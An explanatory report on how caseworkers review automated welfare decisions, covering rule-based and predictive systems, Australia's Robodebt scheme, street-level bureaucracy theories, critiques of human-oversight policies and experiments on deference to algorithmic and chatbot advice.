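# Human oversight of automated decisions in welfare agencies: why the same tool produces different outcomes in different local contexts

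## How an automated recommendation reaches a caseworker

Welfare agencies decide who receives money, who gets help finding work, and when to investigate how a family treats its children. Automated decision-making (ADM) systems now do part of this work. An ADM system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, using fixed rules or statistical prediction. In many offices, its output goes first to a caseworker, the official who handles that person's case and formally makes the final decision.

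Job centres use automated decision-making (ADM) systems for profiling, which means sorting jobseekers into groups by a score. Their group determines what help they can get. Municipal welfare offices use ADM systems to calculate financial need by comparing a household's income with the cost of a basic standard of living. Child protection agencies use them to give a report of suspected maltreatment a risk score, a number expressing the predicted chance of a future event such as the child's removal from home. Staff consult the score when deciding whether to screen the report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without one).

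The technology varies widely. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* (2025), a policy brief from a research project in eight European countries, lists static decision trees, predictive risk scoring and applications that run on large language models. But even with the same program, two offices can reach different results for the same person, often because of what they do before and after the software runs.

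### Rules, predictions and confirmation

A rule-based system applies instructions that people wrote in advance, such as paying a household the difference when its income falls below a set amount. The same entries always produce the same answer, and anyone with the rulebook can retrace it. A predictive system applies a formula derived from the records of earlier clients. Its developers use a statistical procedure to find which characteristics went together with a later outcome, and the program applies the resulting weights to each new client. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) describes learned systems as less predictable than programmed ones and prone to inherit bias from their data. It does not treat simple rules as safe either, since a rule can encode its writers' prejudices.

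A prediction is harder for a caseworker to check than the result of a needs calculator, where a wrong entry shows up in the arithmetic. A predicted 30 per cent chance of long-term unemployment is difficult to fault because it is compatible with the jobseeker finding work next week and with years out of work. The caseworker can still ask whether something about this client makes past clients a poor comparison.

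Full automation means that the software's output takes effect without anyone confirming it. Norway processes applications for child benefit and unemployment benefit automatically, sometimes with no person involved, according to *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Harmonization in Multi-Level Governance Welfare Practices* (Petroons, Brotcorne and colleagues, 2025). Elsewhere the software only makes a recommendation, which a caseworker must confirm. Human review means that the caseworker examines the recommendation and has the power to depart from it. Human oversight includes this review as well as supervision, monitoring and the power to stop the system.

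The formal distinction between a recommendation and a decision can disappear in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out that if an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". It stems from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says agencies should presume that the system is deciding by itself and design their safeguards accordingly.

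### One applicant, two offices

An invented case shows where offices can differ. A woman with one child works in a café and applies for monthly support. She earned €1,300 last month but averaged €1,100 a month over three months. Her rent is €750, her brother gives her €150 a month, and she spends €90 a month on medicine. Offices A and B use the same rule-based calculator, which adds her rent and €1,000 for the household's other living costs, then subtracts her income.

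| Point in the process | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Data entered | Last month's wage (€1,300) and a standard rent (€650): shortfall €350 | Average wage (€1,100) and actual rent (€750): shortfall €650 |
| Local settings and rules | Counts the brother's €150 as income: shortfall €200 | Ignores gifts from relatives: shortfall still €650 |
| Reading of the output | Caseworker takes €200 as the whole picture | Caseworker notices that the form has no field for medicine |
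| Decision | Accepts €200 | Overrides, and records a need of €740 |
| Help available | Local ceiling of €150 | Local ceiling of €500 |
| Monthly payment | €150 | €500 |

Neither office has made an arithmetical mistake. Most of the difference opens up before the calculator has produced anything for a caseworker to review.

Caseworkers often supply the data behind an automated recommendation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork in a child welfare agency where algorithms were used at critical points of the process and caseworkers had to collect data for them as part of their daily work. Polish job centres sorted jobseekers into three categories after frontline staff interviewed them at a computer, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* In both settings, someone has to turn a person's circumstances into entries on a form.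 For example, a client might say that she "could probably" work evenings, and the caseworker has to tick yes or no.

Local settings and rules determine what the software does with those entries, or which entries an office allows. Belgium's needs calculator, for example, lets municipalities choose how savings, debts and children's earnings count, as Petroons and colleagues explain. For a risk score, the equivalent setting might be the threshold above which an office must investigate a report. An office that sets the threshold at 15 on a 20-point scale will investigate a family that scores 17, but an office that sets it at 18 will leave the same family alone.

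A caseworker may read a recommended sum of €200 as a ceiling, a minimum or a rough guide, depending on what managers have told staff and what staff know about the calculation. The EDPS recommends that systems give a confidence score and a clear rationale with each output, so that an official can judge how far to trust it. A caseworker in a hurry may still look only at the recommended sum.

The caseworker either accepts the recommendation or overrides it by recording a different decision. The override rate is the share of recommendations that caseworkers override. Officials who are formally allowed to override may still hold back, because they may have to answer for departing from a recommendation that later proves correct. The EDPS lists this fear among the reasons for holding back, along with officials' feeling that the system has expertise they lack.

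A caseworker who disagrees with a recommendation can also work around it without recording an override, for instance by changing the answers on the form until the recommendation changes. The record then looks as if the caseworker agreed with the tool. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found practices of this sort in Poland's job centres, where staff were critical of the profiling tool but reluctant to correct it openly.

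The last point is the help that an office can give. A profile that entitles a jobseeker to training does little good in a town whose courses are full, and calculating a shortfall does not guarantee that the office will cover it. In the invented case, the override made no difference to the applicant, because Office B would have paid €500 whether its caseworker had accepted €650 or recorded €740. A log of overrides would record that €90 disagreement but not the choices about wages, rent, gifts and ceilings that produced the €350 gap between the two payments.

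Officials exercise discretion, the freedom they have in applying rules to a case, throughout this process. *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* (Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen, 2025) describes discretion as many small judgements about context and nuances in the information, rather than the single yes-or-no decision people often picture. Each judgement feeds into the final decision, and most stay invisible. If this account is right, an agency that counts only overrides measures a small part of the discretion its staff exercise. Managers or local politicians make some of the choices in the table, and no individual caseworker can change those.

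### Review removed, review on paper, review with power

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes human review. The Department of Human Services started the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments to benefit recipients, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Australian Computer Society article *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the department divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings, and automatically raised a debt where the estimate did not match the income the person had reported.

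Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation wrongly counts A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* describes how caseworkers used to check information by hand before a data match led to a debt, and how the Robodebt scheme passed the task of validating the calculation to the people who received the debt notices. To contest a debt, a recipient needed payslips for the period in question, which could be years in the past. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, neither gave accurate results nor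 complied with social security law. Its report, quoted by Murray and colleagues, states that in the scheme's online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to the ACS. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

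A caseworker with time to check payslips would have caught many of the false debts, but one instructed to accept the averages would have approved them, because the department had adopted the faulty rule as policy. Reviewing single cases can protect particular people from a bad rule, but someone with authority over the system has to withdraw the rule.

The second caseworker is an example of review that exists only on paper. An official signs each decision but lacks the time, information or authority to depart from the recommendation. Australia may now have a version of this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions. But according to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), reviewers in some current programmes, whether inside the department or at the appeals tribunal, can only order another assessment,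 after which the system makes the decision again. This may help someone whose data were wrong the first time, but not someone whose data are right and whose situation the rules handle badly.

Review that exists only on paper is hard to recognise from outside. A caseworker who accepts 99 recommendations in 100 may be rubber-stamping them, or may have examined each and found it sound. The caseworker's working conditions are better evidence. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask what options the person has, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and what accountability and liability come with the decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) states that intervention requires someone with both the competence and the authority to change the output. Where an office meets these conditions, review can change a decision,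 though not necessarily for the better, since a caseworker with full authority to override can also replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

### Why agencies keep a person in the process

The most obvious reason welfare agencies send automated recommendations to a caseworker is that the law often requires them to. The EU's data protection regulation, for instance, includes human intervention among its safeguards against fully automated decisions.

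Agencies also expect a person to catch errors. Predictive systems can amplify bias in the records they learn from, and automated systems in general may fail to identify unusual cases, as Wagner and colleagues note. Neither problem is visible on the caseworker's screen. The EDPS warns that a system without an explicit mechanism for handing unusual cases to a person will process them like any others.

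The data can also miss relevant circumstances. The EDPS gives the example of a benefit system handling a claim in which income records conflict with what the applicant declared, or in which no document shows the applicant's hardship. A caseworker can telephone the applicant and ask. This is probably the strongest practical argument for keeping a person involved, because even better software can only weigh what somebody has entered. But it depends on caseworkers meeting or speaking to clients, which is less and less safe to assume. AUTO-WELF describes a shift from personal contact to digital self-service and chatbots, and reports that many caseworkers feel they are losing their specialist knowledge.

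However, people have long worried that officials with wide discretion can be arbitrary or discriminatory, and ADM systems appeal partly because they might treat like cases alike. Each override brings back the discretion that the software was meant to remove, whether or not the reasons are good.

The remaining reason is responsibility. A person who loses a benefit can ask a named official to explain the decision, and a court or a manager can hold that official to account. Green (2022) argues, however, that policies of human oversight let agencies and software vendors shirk accountability for the harm that algorithms do. The caseworker in office A, for example, would answer for a payment of €150, though her managers chose the standard rent, the treatment of gifts and the ceiling. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce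 evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The justification should then need democratic approval.

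## Theories of why review differs between offices

Researchers had an explanation for differences between welfare offices long before caseworkers received automated recommendations. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over the benefits or penalties they hand out. Where the rules leave questions open, an official may have to decide whether an applicant is employable, or whether a student's parents count as unwilling to pay for the student's education. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, quote Lipsky's main claim that the decisions, routines and coping devices of such officials "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

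Lipsky's officials lack the time to give every case the attention the rules assume, so they develop habits for managing their workload. Chang and Brewer (2022) describe this position as paradoxical because the work depends on professional expertise and discretion, yet dense rules and clients' demands constrain it.

On Lipsky's account, equally busy offices with the same tool can be expected to catch different errors, because checking automated recommendations competes with caseworkers' other tasks for time and offices develop different habits about which cases to check. Suppose a caseworker receives 30 recommendations a day and has six hours for them. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can check 12 and only glance at the other 18. Staff in one office have fallen into the habit of checking the cases of clients who complain, while staff in another check the largest payments, though no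 manager chose either policy. Both offices check 40 per cent of their cases, but the first misses errors against people who do not know they can complain, and the second misses small underpayments.

### Where discretion goes when software arrives

Bovens and Zouridis argue that the official Lipsky described has disappeared from some large agencies, and that system designers now hold the discretion. Their evidence comes from two Dutch cases, student grants and traffic fines.

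Grant officials once judged for themselves how gifted and how poor each applicant was. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

The first computers, installed in the mid-1960s, only stored records and printed decisions. Automating each step pushed the agency to standardise the step before it. Printing decisions from a template required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard way of assessing applicants, which required the same information about each of them. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in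 the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that follows it, applicants enter their own data and the remaining staff maintain the system, manage it, or answer questions and objections.

The law limited officials' discretion over speeding fines in the Netherlands as much as the software did. Police officers could once let a driver off with a warning, and prosecutors could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. From 1990, the country handled these offences under administrative law, with cameras, a central computer system and fixed fines. The new law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign, so prosecutors could not have granted one whatever software they used.

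Bovens and Zouridis locate the new discretion in the work of turning a law into a program, where designers decide what a vague term means and how one process connects to another. The designers of the student grant system built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's mistake affects everyone, whereas a prejudiced grant official could harm only the students whose files he handled. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes similar backstage decisions, and discrepancies between law and algorithm, in the development of Poland's profiling tool. This supports the claim that designers gain discretion, but it does not show that caseworkers lose the same amount, since one group can gain discretion without another losing it.

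Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. In their account, the shift comes more easily where the law has an if/then form than where it lists interests for an official to weigh. It is also easier in a centralised organisation, because many independent agencies would be under much less pressure to build a common system. Municipal welfare offices are fairly independent of one another, and staff weigh a child's interests under child protection law. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect caseworkers' discretion to disappear in either setting, even if it is accurate for student grants.

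### Three predictions

Later researchers proposed competing theses about how software affects the discretion of frontline staff. Buffat (2015) named two of them in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, a review of what was then a small literature. The curtailment thesis is that discretion shrinks or disappears, and the enablement thesis is that technology gives frontline workers new resources to act with. A third possibility, continuation, is that officials carry on much as they did before.

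| Thesis | Expected pattern across offices | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Curtailment | Decisions on similar cases become more alike | Offices stay as far apart as they were |
| Enablement | Differences appear in new places, such as data entry or the use of a score | Caseworkers ignore the new information and options |
| Continuation | Old differences persist, so a generous office stays generous | The gap between offices narrows, or the generous and strict offices change places |

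Research since 2002 only partly supports the curtailment thesis. Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to the original claim with two newer case studies, again focusing on large administrative organisations. Luo (2024), a master's thesis that systematically reviews research on government technology and frontline discretion, found new forms of discretion emerging and little empirical support for a general move to system-level bureaucracy. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that digital tools gave frontline staff more information about people's situations, as the enablement thesis predicts. But the same staff used the tools only in part and preferred their traditional dealings with clients, which looks more like continuation. Paraciani and Rizza describe this mixture by distinguishing "digital" from "analogic" discretion. The mixture suggests that the theses may each be right about different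 steps in the same official's work.

An override rate of 2 per cent could have any of three explanations. Caseworkers may have no real power to disagree (curtailment), they may enter the data in a way that produces the recommendation they want (enablement), or they may accept the recommendation and then help the client through some older channel (continuation). To tell these apart, a researcher needs the final decisions on comparable cases from before and after the software was introduced, and preferably some record of what happened in between.

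### Psychology and context

None of these theses explains why a caseworker who can override a recommendation would not do so. According to *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska 2025), earlier research mostly looked for an explanation in people's cognitive limits. Checking takes effort and the software is usually right, which encourages automation bias. Researchers have tested for this bias in experiments with officials.

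A tendency that people everywhere share could explain why review is weak in general, but not why it is weaker in one town than in the next, unless the two offices had recruited different sorts of people. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that caseworkers' surroundings also shape how they review recommendations, and that researchers had neither developed a theory of these surroundings nor studied them systematically. Her earlier article with Zieleńska linked the reluctance of Poland's critical caseworkers to override recommendations to their context. Automation bias explains that reluctance poorly, because someone who distrusts a recommendation but lets it stand is not over-trusting the machine.

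Studying caseworkers who transfer between offices would help show whether differences in review come from the individual or the office. Suppose a caseworker who accepts nearly every recommendation moves to an office where colleagues often question them. If she continues to accept nearly all of them, the cause is probably her own psychology, but if she begins to question them too, it is probably the office. Both can contribute, since hurry and tiredness make mental shortcuts more tempting. An agency that considers only the psychological explanation will train staff about automation bias but leave their caseload unchanged.

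### The four-factor framework

Sztandar-Sztanderska sorts the context of human oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Her framework draws on the street-level bureaucracy research that began with Lipsky and on research on human-computer interaction. She illustrates it with a mixed-methods study of the Polish profiling tool. In an earlier article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska grouped their findings under policy, organisation and differences between individuals.

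Policy, meaning the law and ministry instructions, can discourage overrides without forbidding them. If the rules let caseworkers depart from a recommendation but don't define a good reason for doing so, every override is a personal risk, and electronic monitoring by superiors increases that risk. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list both ambiguous policy and electronic surveillance among the influences in Poland. A ministry could test this explanation by specifying good grounds for overriding and no longer monitoring individual caseworkers. If caseworkers then overrode no more often and used just as many workarounds, policy is very unlikely to have been what held them back.

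The organisational explanation attributes differences in review to managers and working conditions. Managers pass the ministry's instructions on to caseworkers, so the same circular can reach staff in one office as "use your judgement" and in another as "head office wants few exceptions". Caseload matters because, as Lipsky argued, staff with too many cases rely on routines and shortcuts. If this explanation is right, an office that hires more staff should begin to examine recommendations more thoroughly, and offices with different managers should differ even when their clients are alike. Finding that neither caseload nor managers' guidance made any difference among similar clients would count against it.

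Professionalism concerns what caseworkers know and what they feel responsible for. A social worker trained to assess a child's safety can compare a risk score with her own judgement. Someone trained only to complete the form has no such basis for comparison, and may regard the decision as the system's responsibility. A test of this theory should count corrective overrides, meaning overrides of recommendations that were in fact wrong, because trained staff might override more often and also be wrong more often. If trained and untrained staff with equal time and authority made corrective overrides equally often, the framework would be wrong that professional knowledge helps caseworkers correct the tool's errors.

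Technological explanations concern what the screen shows, when it shows it, and how much work an override takes. A caseworker who sees the reasons for a recommendation can check them, but one who sees only a category has to reconstruct the reasons or trust the result. If an override also means filling in two more pages, trusting the result is less work. An agency could test one such feature by changing it while keeping the staff, rules and caseload the same. If caseworkers still reviewed recommendations the same way, that would be evidence against that feature's importance, but not against the importance of every other feature of the software.

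When every office uses the same national tool under the same national rules, two of the four factors, policy and technology, cannot by themselves explain differences between offices. They can do so in combination with local conditions. For example, having to complete two extra pages for every override is a nuisance in a quiet office but prohibitive in a busy one. Similarly, managers in different offices will interpret a vague instruction differently. The combinations are therefore probably more interesting than the separate factors.

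The framework is broad enough that nearly any difference between offices fits under one of its headings, so a researcher who finds that "contextual factors" matter has not learned much. It also does not rank the factors by importance, and its demonstration covers one tool in one country. The framework is useful as a list of places to look, but it becomes a testable theory only when someone adds predictions like those above.

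### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green is not very hopeful that a better context would improve weak review. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and finds that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do so effectively. Research on people who work with algorithms suggests that they cannot perform the oversight that the policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies are therefore worse than ineffective, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt, and frontline staff take the blame when the system does harm.

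Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, observes that human oversight appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to introduce and easy to see. She warns that it may become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person to the process.

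The argument depends largely on whether "cannot" in the first step means that people fail at the task under any conditions an agency could provide, or only under the conditions agencies usually provide. Some of the obstacles Green names come from those usual conditions. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comments to the Financial Times on human checks of decisions to ban Gmail accounts. Green said that the overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, and that people may also be bad at evaluating such decisions. An agency can change the schedule, but it is less clear whether it can make people good at evaluating the decisions. Green accepts that some improvement in oversight is possible but doubts that it would be enough.

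The reply to Green is that review fails under particular conditions, many of which agencies control. *From satisficing to artificing* offers some support. Snow interviewed frontline officials about algorithmic decision tools and looked for three patterns: ignoring the tool, deferring to it, and combining it with one's own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Combining was the most common, followed by ignoring, and deference was rare. Five conditions appeared to influence how officials used the tools. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply submit to algorithms. But interviews are a poor way to detect deference, because few professionals will say that they just approve what a tool recommends, and a person with automation bias may sincerely believe that she weighed the evidence. Officials who combine a tool with their own judgement may also still miss its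 errors.

A caseworker who receives 30 recommendations a day would need 15 hours to check them all properly, so the agency would have to employ two and a half people for every one it employs now. An agency that bought the software to save staff time is unlikely to hire them. It could instead check a sample, or only the cases where an error would do serious harm, but then it could no longer say that a person reviews every decision.

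Some failures would persist even if offices had plenty of staff. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo et al., 2026) shows that systems with a person in the loop involve many technical design decisions and can fail for reasons outside that person's control. For example, if the software sends a caseworker only the cases it has marked as doubtful, she will never see the ones it has wrongly marked as safe, however much time she has. It is up to the designers and whoever supervises them to fix this.

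The second step of the argument, that oversight policies legitimise faulty systems, is harder to test because it implies that some agencies would have rejected or withdrawn a tool if they could not have promised a human check. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows at least that an agency can adopt a faulty system without a human check, but not whether the promise of oversight helped other systems gain acceptance. The point about blame seems stronger because it doesn't depend on what agencies would otherwise have done.

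Human involvement may also have a value that error rates do not measure. Koulu argues that people who seek justice expect to meet a decision-maker and feel heard, and that human discretion brings proportion and common sense to the law. Koulu discusses the legal scholar Rouvroy's suggestion that the pauses and apparent inefficiencies of court procedure may give decision-makers time to think. An agency could accept all of Green's evidence on errors and still want a caseworker to speak to a family before taking away its income. It would then need to justify the conversation for its own sake and find another way to catch the software's mistakes.

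The two sides are closer in practice than they first appear. Anyone who replies that oversight works under the right conditions has to name those conditions and show that an agency meets them, and Green wants agencies to produce that kind of evidence before they adopt a system. They disagree mainly about what an agency should do when nobody has the evidence, and Green would have it wait.

### A simulation of how review becomes ratification

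The order in which a caseworker sees information is one condition that an agency can easily change. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes that early advice, compressed information and heavy workload can together reduce an official's role to little more than confirming the advice, even though the official keeps the formal authority to decide. The paper's term for this is the "optimisation trap".

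The researchers tested the idea in a simulated welfare office that assessed eligibility for benefits. Four open-source language models played the reviewers who decided the cases. A separate set of equations tracked how the reviewers divided their attention and how their trust in the algorithm changed with experience. The researchers compared reviewers who saw the algorithm's recommendation first with reviewers who had to form a provisional assessment before seeing it. Twelve runs of the simulation produced 16,070 decisions over 120 agent-days, where an agent-day is one reviewer's working day.

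Seeing the recommendation first reduced the rate at which reviewers corrected errors in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model. For example, if reviewers who formed their own view first corrected 60 of every 100 wrong recommendations, those who saw the recommendation first would correct about 17 to 43.

In the simulation, reviewers also relied more on the algorithm in unusual cases when it did better on routine ones, but only if they saw its advice first. The shifts in their attention did not reliably improve accuracy for applicants with missing documents or income from gig work. If caseworkers behaved the same way, those in two towns could review the same tool's decisions differently simply because their clients differed. Staff in a town of mostly salaried employees would regularly see the tool succeed and would be badly prepared for the occasional courier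 with five sources of income.

Much depends on that "if". A language model does not fear a reprimand, and it has no client across the desk and no colleagues whose habits it might pick up, so the simulation leaves out much of what the four-factor framework includes. The researchers also wrote the equations for attention and trust, so results that depend on those equations partly reflect their assumptions. All four models changed in the same direction, which makes the effect less likely to be a quirk of one of them, but language models learn from overlapping text and may share the same weaknesses. The large number of decisions makes the estimates for these models more precise, but it does not make the models more like caseworkers. Agents averaged about 134 decisions a day, or less than four minutes each in an eight-hour day, which is far less time than a caseworker would need to check a payslip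 and telephone an applicant.

The paper presents its results as directional evidence, not as estimates of human behaviour. A simulation of this kind can show that early advice is enough to weaken review if reviewers work as the model assumes. An agency could investigate whether this happens in a job centre by having some caseworkers write down a provisional decision before they see the recommendation.

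## Controlled experiments on officials who receive algorithmic advice

Experiments with people avoid the main weakness of that simulation, which used language models in place of officials. Researchers usually ask participants to decide invented cases, called vignettes, and randomly vary the advice that comes with them. Suppose 400 caseworkers read the same file about a mother whose bank statements don't match her declared income, and half of them also see a recommendation to refuse her claim. If 60 per cent of those who see the recommendation refuse the claim, compared with 45 per cent of the others, the recommendation very probably caused the difference, because the researchers chose at random who saw it.

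Agency records rarely show as clearly as experiments do whether algorithmic advice changed a decision, because the claims that software recommends refusing are often weak ones that caseworkers would have refused anyway. Researchers who write vignettes can also give each case a known right answer, so they can tell whether an official who overrode the advice corrected a mistake or made one.

Experiments on algorithmic advice seem to disagree partly because they use different comparisons and so measure different things. Researchers may compare algorithmic advice with no advice, with the same advice from a human expert, or with algorithmic advice that is wrong. A caseworker who follows a bad recommendation as readily from a colleague as from a computer shows no automation bias in a comparison with human advice, even though she might have decided correctly with no advice.

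### Advice from a machine or from a person

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared algorithmic with human advice. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias, defined as greater deference to algorithmic than to human advice.

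The second experiment, with 904 participants, again compared algorithmic with human advice and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. The effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice, which suggests that people use advice this way in general.

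Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants for their third experiment. Again they found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had used an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in training, or in how carefully they answer questions about ethnicity. Repeating the experiment in a country without such a scandal would help to separate these explanations.

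### When the advice is wrong

A recent experiment compared caseworkers who received advice with caseworkers who did not, and its results look much more like deference. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food assistance but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 received no advice, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers put the suggestions into the test beforehand so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53 to 100 per cent.

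The control group answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70 per cent, and even those with the least accurate chatbots averaged 57 per cent. But the overall average doesn't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues could compare correct, incorrect and missing suggestions directly on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw an incorrect one. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy at which a chatbot's help and harm would cancel out.

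| Questions | Correct answers without advice | With a correct suggestion | With an incorrect suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

On hard questions, caseworkers without advice did about as well as guessing, so even a poor chatbot helps. On easy questions they were already much more accurate, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy more. A chatbot that is right 70 per cent of the time would raise accuracy in an office whose staff find most questions hard, but lower it in an office whose staff already know most of the answers. Two offices could therefore get opposite results from the same tool even if their caseworkers were equally willing to follow it.

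The break-even figures are rough. They assume that caseworkers follow suggestions equally often from good and bad chatbots, which roughly matches Gosciak and colleagues' finding that agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. However, only four questions counted as easy, and the researchers sorted questions by how well the control group had done on them. Some questions may have counted as easy or hard only because of which caseworkers happened to get them, which would exaggerate the harm from wrong advice on easy questions and the benefit of right advice on hard ones.

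Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was came to only 0.04. They also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. Because the same caseworkers also relied too much on the chatbot when it was wrong, training that only made them more sceptical would reduce that error but lead them to reject more good advice.

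### Overseers of a biased system

Bias is harder for overseers to catch, because a biased recommendation can look reasonable in each individual case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether human overseers prevent discrimination by a biased system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, not welfare staff.

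Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

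Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the recommendations in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the system was biased. Choosing at random between the two applicants would have produced 50 per cent agreement, so participants were far from following the system automatically. The recommendations still changed whom they chose. Professionals who decided without recommendations favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

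A weak influence on individual choices can add up when it always favors the same group. If advice changes one choice in 20, always from a woman to a man, women lose a noticeable number of jobs, even if each overseer rejects many recommendations. An agency would miss this if it took a high override rate as proof that its staff were correcting a biased system.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when it is good. They write that participants overrode the fair system to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic system more when its advice matched their preferences. Their statistics support only a weaker version of this apparent selective adherence, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with the fair system, the generic system and no system. The advice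 seems to have affected choices alongside people's own biases, without strengthening or removing those biases.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for overseers who have only the information the system has. The researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the software the same information about each applicant, so the professionals lacked the advantage of a caseworker who can telephone an applicant or notice something missing from the form. Their incentives also differed from a caseworker's. The generic system predicted performance better than the fair one, so participants who resisted its bias could expect to earn less.

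Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that workplaces also influence overseers' decisions. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective, showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm's advice. Managers might therefore reduce bias more by instructing overseers to correct for it than by leaving each overseer to decide whether to do so.

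### Why people defer in some experiments and not in others

Some experiments find that people are more inclined to reject algorithmic advice than to defer to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' lower rate might reflect their training or the academy's selection of students. Neither group was deciding welfare cases.

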